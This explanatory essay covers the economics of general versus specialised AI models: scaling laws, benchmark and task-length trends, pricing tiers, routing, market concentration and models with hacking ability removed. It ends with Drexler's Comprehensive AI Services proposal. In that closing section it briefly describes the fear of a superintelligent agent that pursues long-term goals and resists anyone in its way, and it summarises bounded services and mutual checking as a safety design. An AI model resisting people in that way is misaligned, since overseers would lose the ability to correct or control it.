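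Suppose a firm would spend $1 million a year on a general model at today's prices, but could spend $450,000 to build an equally good specialist that costs one-eleventh as much to run. If the general model's cost falls 13-fold a year, the specialist saves about $270,000 before it loses its advantage. That is less than it cost to build, so the firm should wait. If the cost falls only 2.1-fold a year, the specialist saves about $950,000, and the firm should build it.

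## Whether general capability meets diminishing returns

General models could stop gaining on specialists because they stop improving, or because further improvement stops being useful. A developer's spending benefits customers through four steps. More computing reduces the model's prediction errors, fewer errors raise its test scores, a model with higher scores can finish more work, and the finished work has economic value. Returns follow a different curve at each step, and people who disagree about diminishing returns are often looking at different steps.

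Returns can shrink on one link and grow on the next. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as much computing power, and the share of steps it gets wrong falls from 2% to 1%. Its test score rises by only one point, from 98% to 99%, but it can now do a job about twice as long before it makes a mistake, so it may be able to take on work that nobody would have given it before. If every finished job then waits a year for a regulator's approval, much of that gain disappears. The value of extra computing power depends on the slopes of all four curves multiplied together, so a flat stretch on one can cancel a steep stretch on another.

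### From computing to prediction error

Developers measure a language model's prediction error, called the loss, on text they kept out of training. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over the whole text. Some call this average log-perplexity.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law when developers increase computing, data or the number of weights. A common version of the law is

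L = E + A ÷ C^α,

where L is the loss, C the computing, and A and α are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, since nobody can predict every word of a text they have not seen. The table uses invented numbers: E = 0.6, A = 0.4 and α = 0.1.

| Computing | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.852 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.052 |

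Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about a fifth less than the previous one did. The law therefore implies diminishing returns, and even a developer that multiplied its computing by ten every year would see the loss fall by less each year.

By 2025 many people thought that returns had become much worse than this. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they thought so because GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed its users, and GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5 had. The article argues that this was a pause. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a training run on the old trend would have used about half of them for three months. Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models.

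Later evidence supports the idea of a pause. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation from inside a closed lab that pretraining still improves models.

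The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token from 40% to 47%. Since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, a typical passage of 100 tokens becomes about three million times as likely.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A further fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

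The factor of seven is uncertain. METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, Techkoll reports, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the data, raises a further worry that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens each hold more text, they are harder to predict, which would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

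A speed-up of this kind is consistent with the power law, because the law describes the effect of spending more on the same method, while better methods and data move the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more computing, and better model design the same effect as 3.7 times more. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

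A limit on prediction would affect specialised models differently depending on its cause. If the text itself is unpredictable, no model can do better, however narrow. If developers run out of good data, they should run out first in narrow fields, except where a firm has private records. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that progress also slows when training examples conflict, so that a model improves on some only by getting worse at others. This would affect general models more, because a model with a narrower job should meet fewer of these conflicts, although in the experiments on languages, interference weakened as models grew.

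A stall in pretraining could slow progress in both general and specialised models and still help specialised models relative to general ones. Specialised models built on a general base model would stop receiving better bases, but their existing leads would last longer, just as specialised chips became better investments when improvement in general chips slowed.

### From prediction error to test scores

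Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures.

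| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, although the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points lower than o3. Pachocki accepts that reasoning at length adds much ability without reducing loss. So from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models could improve quickly on tests while their pretraining barely improved.

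In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but METR sees no matching change in the trend of Epoch AI's index or its own. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that this skill can raise test scores independently of loss. If they are right, a slowdown in one of these two sources of progress need not slow the rise in test scores, because the other may make up for it.

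Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models that don't reason at length improved by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At 14 points a year from June, the best score would have been about 168 by then, so the record came roughly five months early. Scores near the top are uncertain by about three points either way, and one high score can't establish a new trend, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

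A straight line on the index does not mean that each year's progress is equally useful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The next 20 points could be worth more or less to a hospital than the 20 between those two models.

Single benchmarks are easier to misread because their scores cannot exceed 100%. In the next table, a model's ability rises by one unit every year. Its chance of answering correctly is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a)), where a is its ability and d is the difficulty of the test. The table compares an easy test (d = 0) with a hard test (d = 4).

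| Year | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

The same steady progress looks like diminishing returns on the easy test, where yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3, and like acceleration on the hard test. Epoch AI's index accounts for this by estimating each test's difficulty along with each model's ability. The measured gap between general and specialised models also shrinks when both approach a test's maximum score, as happened on MedQA.

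METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled out growth in training compute and thought AI's help with research was the most likely cause. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade.

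nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. On the public index, OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. The second speed-up may therefore be the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later at another lab, and if so it may not repeat.

Reinforcement learning seems to improve the abilities that developers train for. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not concentrated on. General models may therefore improve late on an unusual task, which gives a firm that trains on that task a chance to get ahead. Specialists can also use reinforcement learning,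 as Harvey did to make its legal model. A limit on reinforcement learning would hold back both kinds of model, though developers of general models would also bear the cost of preparing them for thousands of tasks at once.

### From test scores to finished work

Most paid work takes many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693. The general formula is

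n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p,

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of job that the model can complete at even odds. As a test score approaches 100%, each extra point becomes more valuable for long jobs.

METR's best-known measurements give the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these lengths for several models. The last column adds the per-minute success rate each length would imply if every minute of human work were an independent step.

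| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 84.1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 99.9% |

From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, success per step rises by only 1.6 points, but task length rises 18-fold. *METR Time Horizons* reports that these lengths doubled about every seven months on the original trend and every 3.5 months among more recent models. The task length estimate for Opus 4.6 is very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

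Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether small gains on single steps add up over many steps. They removed the need for planning or knowledge by giving models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn they told the model which words to look up, and it had to add the numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small models, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

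The experiment also shows that the simple formula can be too optimistic, because errors were not independent. A model became more likely to make new mistakes once its context contained earlier ones. Making the model larger did not fix this, but having it reason before each answer largely did.

Errors can also do less harm than the formula assumes, because a model may detect and correct them. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it can finish jobs ten times as long. Mistakes are easier to catch in programming, where automatic tests often reveal them, than in a legal memo, which has no such test.

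Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model is much worse at a few kinds of step. On Han and colleagues' science questions, for example, about a third of a typical model's mistakes came from reading figures imprecisely.

One unreliable step can lower a job's success rate as much as a hundred reliable ones combined. Suppose a model must complete 100 reading and writing steps, each of which it gets right 99.9% of the time, and read one chart, which it gets right 90% of the time. The model completes the whole job 81% of the time. Cutting the errors on all the other steps tenfold raises this to 89%, while improving only the chart reading to 99% raises it to 90%. Further general progress may therefore bring little benefit until it improves the weak step. A narrow system that reads one type of chart very well could be worth buying, even for a firm that uses a general model for everything else.

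Most employers also want work that succeeds more than half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's headline figures are for 50% success at software tasks, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. The formula suggests that a model with 99.9% reliability per step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but that a task can have only 51 steps if the chance is to be 95%.

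METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them, none requires dealing with other agents, and mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. METR found a similar gap between benchmarks and real work, reporting in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

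Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from inside AI companies. Extrapolations from test scores greatly overestimated how long a task models could complete in real research work. The length of task that models completed with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated length. This is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because employees who trust a model more may give it messier jobs, which would hold down the measured length.

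This arithmetic also applies to specialised models. If a specialist makes one mistake in 200 steps and a general model makes one in 100, their per-step accuracy differs by only half a percentage point, but the specialist can finish jobs twice as long. The specialist's owner can also keep unfamiliar inputs away from it. That protection is lost in jobs that span several fields, where the general model's breadth may prevent the one mistake that would make the job fail.

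### From finished work to economic value

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with another worker or another field, and the answer depends on what the farm already has. More intelligence likewise helps only as far as other factors allow. Amodei's examples of these limits include how fast cells grow, missing data, laws that require clinical trials, and people's habits.

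If a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of analysis and eight of experiments, trials and approval, an AI that does the analysis ten times as fast saves 1.8 years. Another tenfold improvement saves about two more months. After that, faster analysis saves almost no time, even if the model improves as quickly as ever. But a model good enough to design better trials might reduce the eight years to five, which would save more time than both earlier improvements combined. Amodei expects intelligence to make it possible to get around many such obstacles over time, and thinks that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

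A similar jump in value can occur when a model becomes reliable enough to need less human checking. If a report is worth $60 to a firm and costs $2 to generate and $50 to check, the firm gains $8. If a small increase in reliability lets the firm check only one report in ten, the average cost of checking falls to $5 and the gain rises to $53, more than six times as much. Further improvement in reliability is then worth little for that job, because it can save at most another $5 per report.

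AI research provides some of the best recent evidence on bottlenecks. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR, its researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR later estimated about a doubling in Anthropic's overall progress too, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two estimates measure different things, but both are far below eight. Presumably research also needs experiments, chips and decisions, which did not increase eightfold.

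According to the same account, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how firm this conclusion is. Direct measurements are also scarce. METR (2026) explains that experiments accurately comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI are very hard to run, and that benchmarks of AI research often use problems unlike those at leading labs. A lab is also an unusually favourable place to use AI, since much of its work is digital and the people who want the work done can approve it themselves. In a hospital or a court, work done with the same model would be delayed longer by the need to wait for other people.

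Regulatory and physical delays affect general and specialised models alike. A clinical trial takes the same time whichever model proposed the drug. But a specialised model may be easier to approve, because regulators can test a larger share of what it does. Specialised models can also remove some physical delays. For example, AlphaFold's predictions spare biologists some of the laboratory work needed to find a protein's structure.

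When extra quality adds little value to a job, buyers have less reason to care which system is best, so they choose on cost. This makes it harder for specialists to compete on cost, because a given level of general ability keeps getting cheaper. Buyers will still pay for the best model when a rare mistake is very expensive, or when the job is so hard that every system often fails.

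## How prices, product tiers and rules divide the market

Some buyers will pay a lot for a slightly better model, while others only want a cheap one that is good enough. A company with a single general model therefore has a reason to sell it in several versions. Governments and safety concerns divide buyers further by limiting who may use a model and for what. These divisions sometimes create openings for specialised models, but a seller can often serve a separate group by changing only the price, the contract or where the model runs.

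### Economies of scale and scope

Economies of scale come from making more of one product, and economies of scope from making several products together. For two products, a and b, there are economies of scope when

C(a, b) < C(a) + C(b),

where C(a, b) is the cost of making a and b together, and C(a) and C(b) are the costs of making each alone.

Suppose pretraining costs $500 million and adapting a model to one field costs $5 million (invented numbers). One developer serving both law and medicine spends $510 million, while two developers that each pretrain their own model spend $1,010 million in total. But if a free base model is available, two specialists spend $10 million between them, the same as a single firm serving both fields. Economies of scope are therefore a reason to make base models broad, but they don't imply that the same company must sell both the legal product and the medical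 one.

Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scope to be very large, because one model can edit text, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice. The saving from using one model for many tasks is smaller if a narrow model needs less pretraining than a broad one. In the experiments on languages, training one broad model instead of four narrower ones saved only about 4% of the compute. Law and medicine may overlap more or less than languages do, so the saving there is uncertain.

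### The case for a few large suppliers, and the evidence against it

Korinek and Vipra's argument for concentration starts from the cost of training. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If training costs triple each year while the market doubles, a market that can support nine equal developers today can support six next year and four the year after. If the market grows as fast as the costs, the number need not fall, and they think it is unclear which will grow faster.

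Companies that are already large also have an advantage in data and talent. Big technology firms own emails, videos and records of what people do on their platforms, while many websites now block the programs that collect training text. Researchers prefer to work where they will have plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. A lab with better internal models may also develop the next model faster, which would widen its lead.

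A person gains little from other people joining ChatGPT, so the AI market mostly lacks one of the forces that made social networks so concentrated. Users' conversations provide some training data, but Korinek and Vipra say these are not the main source of improvement.

Their own evidence shows that the market was competitive in 2024. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and users comparing the top two models would have preferred the leader only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Passing the original GPT-4 is a weak test, since that model was 20 months old by then, but the narrow gap between the leaders is good evidence of competition.

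OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the share of American businesses paying for its products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. By October, 44.8% of businesses in the same data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. So a market's leader can change even when the market has only two very large suppliers.

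Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that similar models and low switching costs will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. They expect developers to seek profit in products built deeply into customers' work, where switching is harder. If they are right, general-model developers will earn much of their money from specialised products. Customers do not seem to be locked in yet. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* describes contracts in which the buyer has the stronger position and often gets a discount, though this is based on what some businesses told its author. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) finds that the heaviest spenders use several suppliers.

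### Why sell one model in several versions

A developer usually can't tell how much each customer would pay, but it can offer two versions and let customers choose. Suppose it has 100 customers and no running costs. Ten of them value the top version at $100 a month and the basic version at $40. The other 90 value the top version at $30 and the basic one at $25.

| What the developer sells | Who buys | Revenue |
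|---|---|---|
| Top version only, at $100 | 10 customers | $1,000 |
| Basic version only, at $25 | All 100 | $2,500 |
| Top version only, at $30 | All 100 | $3,000 |
| Basic version at $25, top version at $85 | 90 buy basic, 10 buy top | $3,100 |

The top version can't cost more than $85 because each of the ten demanding customers could instead gain $15 by buying the basic version, which costs $25 and is worth $40 to them. They will buy the top version only if they gain at least as much from it.

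With these valuations, selling two versions earns more than selling one only if between 9 and 62 of the 100 customers are demanding. If fewer are, the developer earns more by selling everyone the top version at $30. If more are, it earns more by selling only the top version at $100, which only the demanding customers will buy.

In this example the developer gains $100 from having two versions, but the ten demanding customers lose $550 in total. It is also wasteful, because 90 people get a worse product even though the better one would cost nothing more to supply. Now suppose the top version costs $10 a month per customer to run and the basic one $1. After these costs, the best single version earns $2,400, while the pair earns $2,910. Giving the top version to the other 90 customers would cost $9 more each and be worth only $5 more to each of them, so the basic version saves resources. AI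 is closer to this second case, since large models generally cost more to run than small ones.

The basic version can be a smaller model, or the same model with a limit on how long it reasons or how often a customer may use it. Using a smaller model saves the seller more in running costs.

A cheap rival to the basic version can lower the price of the top version even if none of the top version's customers switch. If another company sells an equivalent of the basic version for $5, the demanding customers could gain $35 by buying it, so the most they would pay for the top version falls from $85 to $65. Open-weight models can put this kind of pressure on flagship prices.

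### What businesses spend their money on

Ramp handles corporate cards and bills for more than 70,000 American businesses and publishes figures on what they spend on AI. Its *Cracks in the AI thesis* covers the first month of Claude Fable 5, the most capable model on the market at the time. In July 2026, Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much per token and made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. Nolan reports in Fortune that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable's price had reached the limit of what businesses would pay.

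One month is a short time to find the most that businesses will pay. A company may take longer to test a new model, and many of Anthropic's customers already had its capable Opus models. Later figures suggest that businesses still spend most of their money near the top of the range. In October, Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's newer Astra together took 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% a month earlier, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). That group includes Opus, so its share is not comparable with Fable's 11.4%. Together, the figures suggest that businesses will pay for very good models, but that many did not think the very best was worth twice the price.

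A few customers also spend far more than the rest, much as in the pricing example. One per cent of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while firms in the top 1% typically spent about $10,200.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support teams rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Ramp expects these teams to favour cheaper, faster models. The average price per token fell by 21% in a month, but total AI spending rose slightly because businesses used many more tokens.

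Some of the cheaper models are specialised. Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* reports that Jev, a model designed to use few tokens on specific business tasks, gained one percentage point of market adoption within a month. Adoption counts every business that pays any amount, so the gain is evidence of interest in such models but only weak evidence of how much work they do.

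Businesses seem to use cheap models alongside expensive ones more often than in place of them. According to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8% of businesses buying AI in June used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spend per employee was about 23 times that of the typical business buying AI.

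### What developers choose when switching is easy

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Because developers can easily switch models there, its records show choices that company budgets don't show. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these records with data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

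No model led in every use. Programmers chose more capable models than other users did, with an average score of 0.51 on an index of test results. Models used for translation had the lowest average, 0.32. Developers working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of input, while those working on translation paid $0.17. The best available model scored above 0.7, but 90% of all tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, so a better general model is apparently not worth its price for much of this work.

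Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of tokens peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the scores may miss differences in ability, or that users worry about privacy, reputation and support. *State of AI* (2026), a separate study of OpenRouter, finds that many nearly free models attract little use because they are not quite reliable or don't suit any particular job.

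That pattern then partly reversed. By July 2026 closed models from the four leading American labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use was still growing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their share of spending would still be 64% if their tokens cost six times as much as the rest, which was roughly the price difference between closed and open models in 2025. OpenRouter's users are mostly young software firms, which probably change models more readily than a hospital or a bank.

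Lower prices may not bring a seller more revenue. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts a model's price by 1%, use of the model on that host rises by slightly more than 1%, so revenue hardly changes. Some of the added use moves from other hosts, so total demand for AI should respond less than this in the short run. Over longer periods, buyers have tended to spend their savings on better models. The price of matching GPT-4's test scores fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed fairly stable in 2025.

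Most firms still do most of their work with one model, even though switching is easy. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others.

### Routing

A software router can instead divide requests among models, sending each to the cheapest one it predicts will be adequate. Some routers estimate how hard the request is. Others try a cheap model first, check the answer, and pass the request to a stronger model if the answer is poor.

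Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per request, a strong one costs 10 cents, and the cheap one is good enough for 70% of requests. Sending everything to the strong model costs 10 cents per request. A router that always predicted correctly would bring the average down to 3.7 cents. Trying the cheap model first would cost 4 cents, plus the cost of checking. In general, trying the cheap model first saves money when

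s > (c + k) ÷ C,

where s is the share of requests that the cheap model handles well enough, c is its cost, k is the cost of checking its answer and C is the cost of the strong model. Without checking costs, the cheap model in this example has to succeed on only 10% of requests. If a person has to check its answers, k will often be larger than C, and the method can't pay.

If 30% of requests are too hard for the cheap model, and a router that predicts difficulty sends it a tenth of those by mistake, 3% of all requests get an inadequate answer. That may be acceptable for product descriptions, but less so for drug doses.

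Ramp (2026) launched its own router in August and says it has cut customers' inference costs by 40% on average and Ramp's own costs by about 30%. The savings come from shortening requests and reusing earlier computation as well as from choosing cheaper models. Ramp has a commercial interest here because it promotes a tool for spending less on AI and also publishes the data suggesting that top models are poor value.

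If the chosen model has open weights, someone must also choose a company to run it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) treats this as a separate step because hosts of the same model differ. Demirer and colleagues found that about 14% of hosts produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), the router first rules out hosts that cannot handle the length or format of a request, then compares the rest on price and speed.

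The developer in the pricing example separates demanding customers from the rest, whereas a router separates demanding tasks from the rest within each customer. A firm that used to buy the top version for everything may now buy it for only a small part of its work, which reduces what a general developer can earn from having the best model. Routing also helps specialised models, because a firm can send a specialist the one kind of request it handles well without giving up its general model. But much of the easy work will go to small general models, which are cheap and need no specialised training.

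### Privacy and language

Some firms cannot send their records to an outside company, or fear that a supplier will train on those records. A contract that forbids training on the data may be enough. If not, the firm can choose a host in its own country with a suitable data policy, or run the model on its own machines. Nolan says American companies are choosing open-weight models partly for assurance about their data.

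None of these arrangements requires a specialised model, since the same weights can run anywhere. But a buyer that insists on using its own machines usually has to choose an open-weight model, and may accept a weaker general model in exchange for control. Harvey and Thomson Reuters changed the weights of open models, but they did this to improve legal work rather than for privacy.

Language also rarely requires a separate model. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues showed that one moderately larger model can serve many more languages equally well. Sharing a model should be especially useful for languages with little text of their own. The seller may still need a translated interface, local support and different prices.

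A separate model makes more sense when buyers in one country need local knowledge as well as a local language. Baichuan-M4, which did well on clinical questions based on Chinese guidelines, may be an example. But a general model might do as well if it could look up the guidelines.

### Nationality and licences

A government can divide the market by restricting who may use a model. In mid-2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Fable 5 for a few weeks on national security grounds, while American customers could still use it. In *AI #175*, thezvi welcomed Fable 5's return but objected that officials had set a precedent for ordering a model's withdrawal at 90 minutes' notice. A foreign company worried about losing access has a reason to keep an open-weight model available, even if it normally uses a better closed one.

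The market may also divide by region if customers prefer local suppliers, though American data give this little support. Ramp finds that fewer than 1% of US firms pay the French developer Mistral, and that demand is low even among multinationals with a European presence. These figures are weak evidence about companies based in Europe, where the preference might be stronger.

Licences can set different terms for customers who use identical weights. Korinek and Vipra describe how Meta let anyone use Llama 3.1 freely except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. Moonshot AI also attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such terms work only if the developer can detect violations and enforce the licence.

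Laws for particular professions usually apply to how people use a model. Korinek and Vipra argue that AI in classrooms should meet the same rules on privacy, discrimination and educational standards as other teaching products. A developer could probably meet a privacy rule through its contract with the school, but a rule about how the product treats children might require extra software or training.

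### Permitted use, and a model with abilities removed

Restrictions on dangerous uses are the clearest example of a rule that can lead to a different model. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. The developer of a closed model can offer the same model to different customers on different terms and withdraw access later. For example, Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Google offered Gemini 4 Argon for cyberdefence before releasing it more widely.

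A developer that publishes the weights loses most of that control, because others can remove safety filters added after training. To restrict an ability, the developer has to change the weights themselves before release.

Moonshot restricted the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found hacking material had become mixed into the text used midway through training and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed this material but kept general programming.

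The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model therefore failed twice as often, at 19% rather than 9.5%. But it beat its predecessor, and 81% is a high score for a model whose training left out material on the subject. General programming skill presumably accounts for much of its remaining hacking ability, since a model that understands code well can often work out how to break it.

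This limits how far a developer can divide the market by removing data. Leaving out a few specialised facts may remove most of an ability that depends on them, but if the ability depends mainly on skills that honest customers also need, the developer can reduce it only partly without making the model worse for everyone. A determined user could also retrain the published model on hacking material, though this takes more work than deleting a filter.

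Governments may soon require such choices. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Under such rules, a company that defends computer systems may find that the general model it can download has been deliberately made worse at security work. It could ask a closed developer for special access to a full-strength general model, which would require different terms but no new model. Or it could buy a model made for security, such as Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

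## One broad agent or many narrow services

A company that buys a specialised security model can also keep its general one and send each job to whichever does it better. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that even the most advanced AI could work similarly, with many limited systems together doing what other researchers expected of a single broad agent. The debate that followed was largely about how easily work can be divided and how much effort it takes to combine the results.

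### Drexler's proposal

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls the idea Comprehensive AI Services. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, which has the same title, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is a service, but maximising a company's profit forever is not, because the job never ends and almost any action might help.

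The collection of services becomes general because one of its tasks is making new services, so no single service has to do everything. If a hospital wants to read a new type of scan, a development service finds out what the staff need and asks about anything unclear. It then trains a model or combines existing services, tests the result, and monitors it in use. Drexler expects AI to automate these steps gradually, since they are human tasks like any other. AI could then improve AI very quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

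A service can do a narrow job using broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation, which benefits from knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology even though the job is only turning one text into another. A general model that a firm uses only for translation would therefore fit his definition. Someone could accept his whole proposal and still expect general models to beat specialised ones at every task.

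Drexler thinks services are practical because software engineers already build large programs from parts with defined functions, which they can test, replace and reuse separately. He also sees little reason to give every product the ability to develop AI, since a translation system doesn't need to design new AI systems. Keeping development separate lets a company use far more computing for it than any single use would justify, and pool data from all the copies of a product. A maker of self-driving cars, for instance, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. The finished product also stays the same while people test it.

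His safety argument responds to the fear that a superintelligent agent would pursue a long-term goal and resist anyone who got in the way. A system that finishes its job with each document has little need for long-term plans, and training it hard for speed and accuracy should remove thinking that doesn't help with that job. Shah compares this to optimising a racing car for speed, which doesn't make it better at carrying passengers. Services also exchange information through defined channels, so people can limit what each one receives and have other services check its work.

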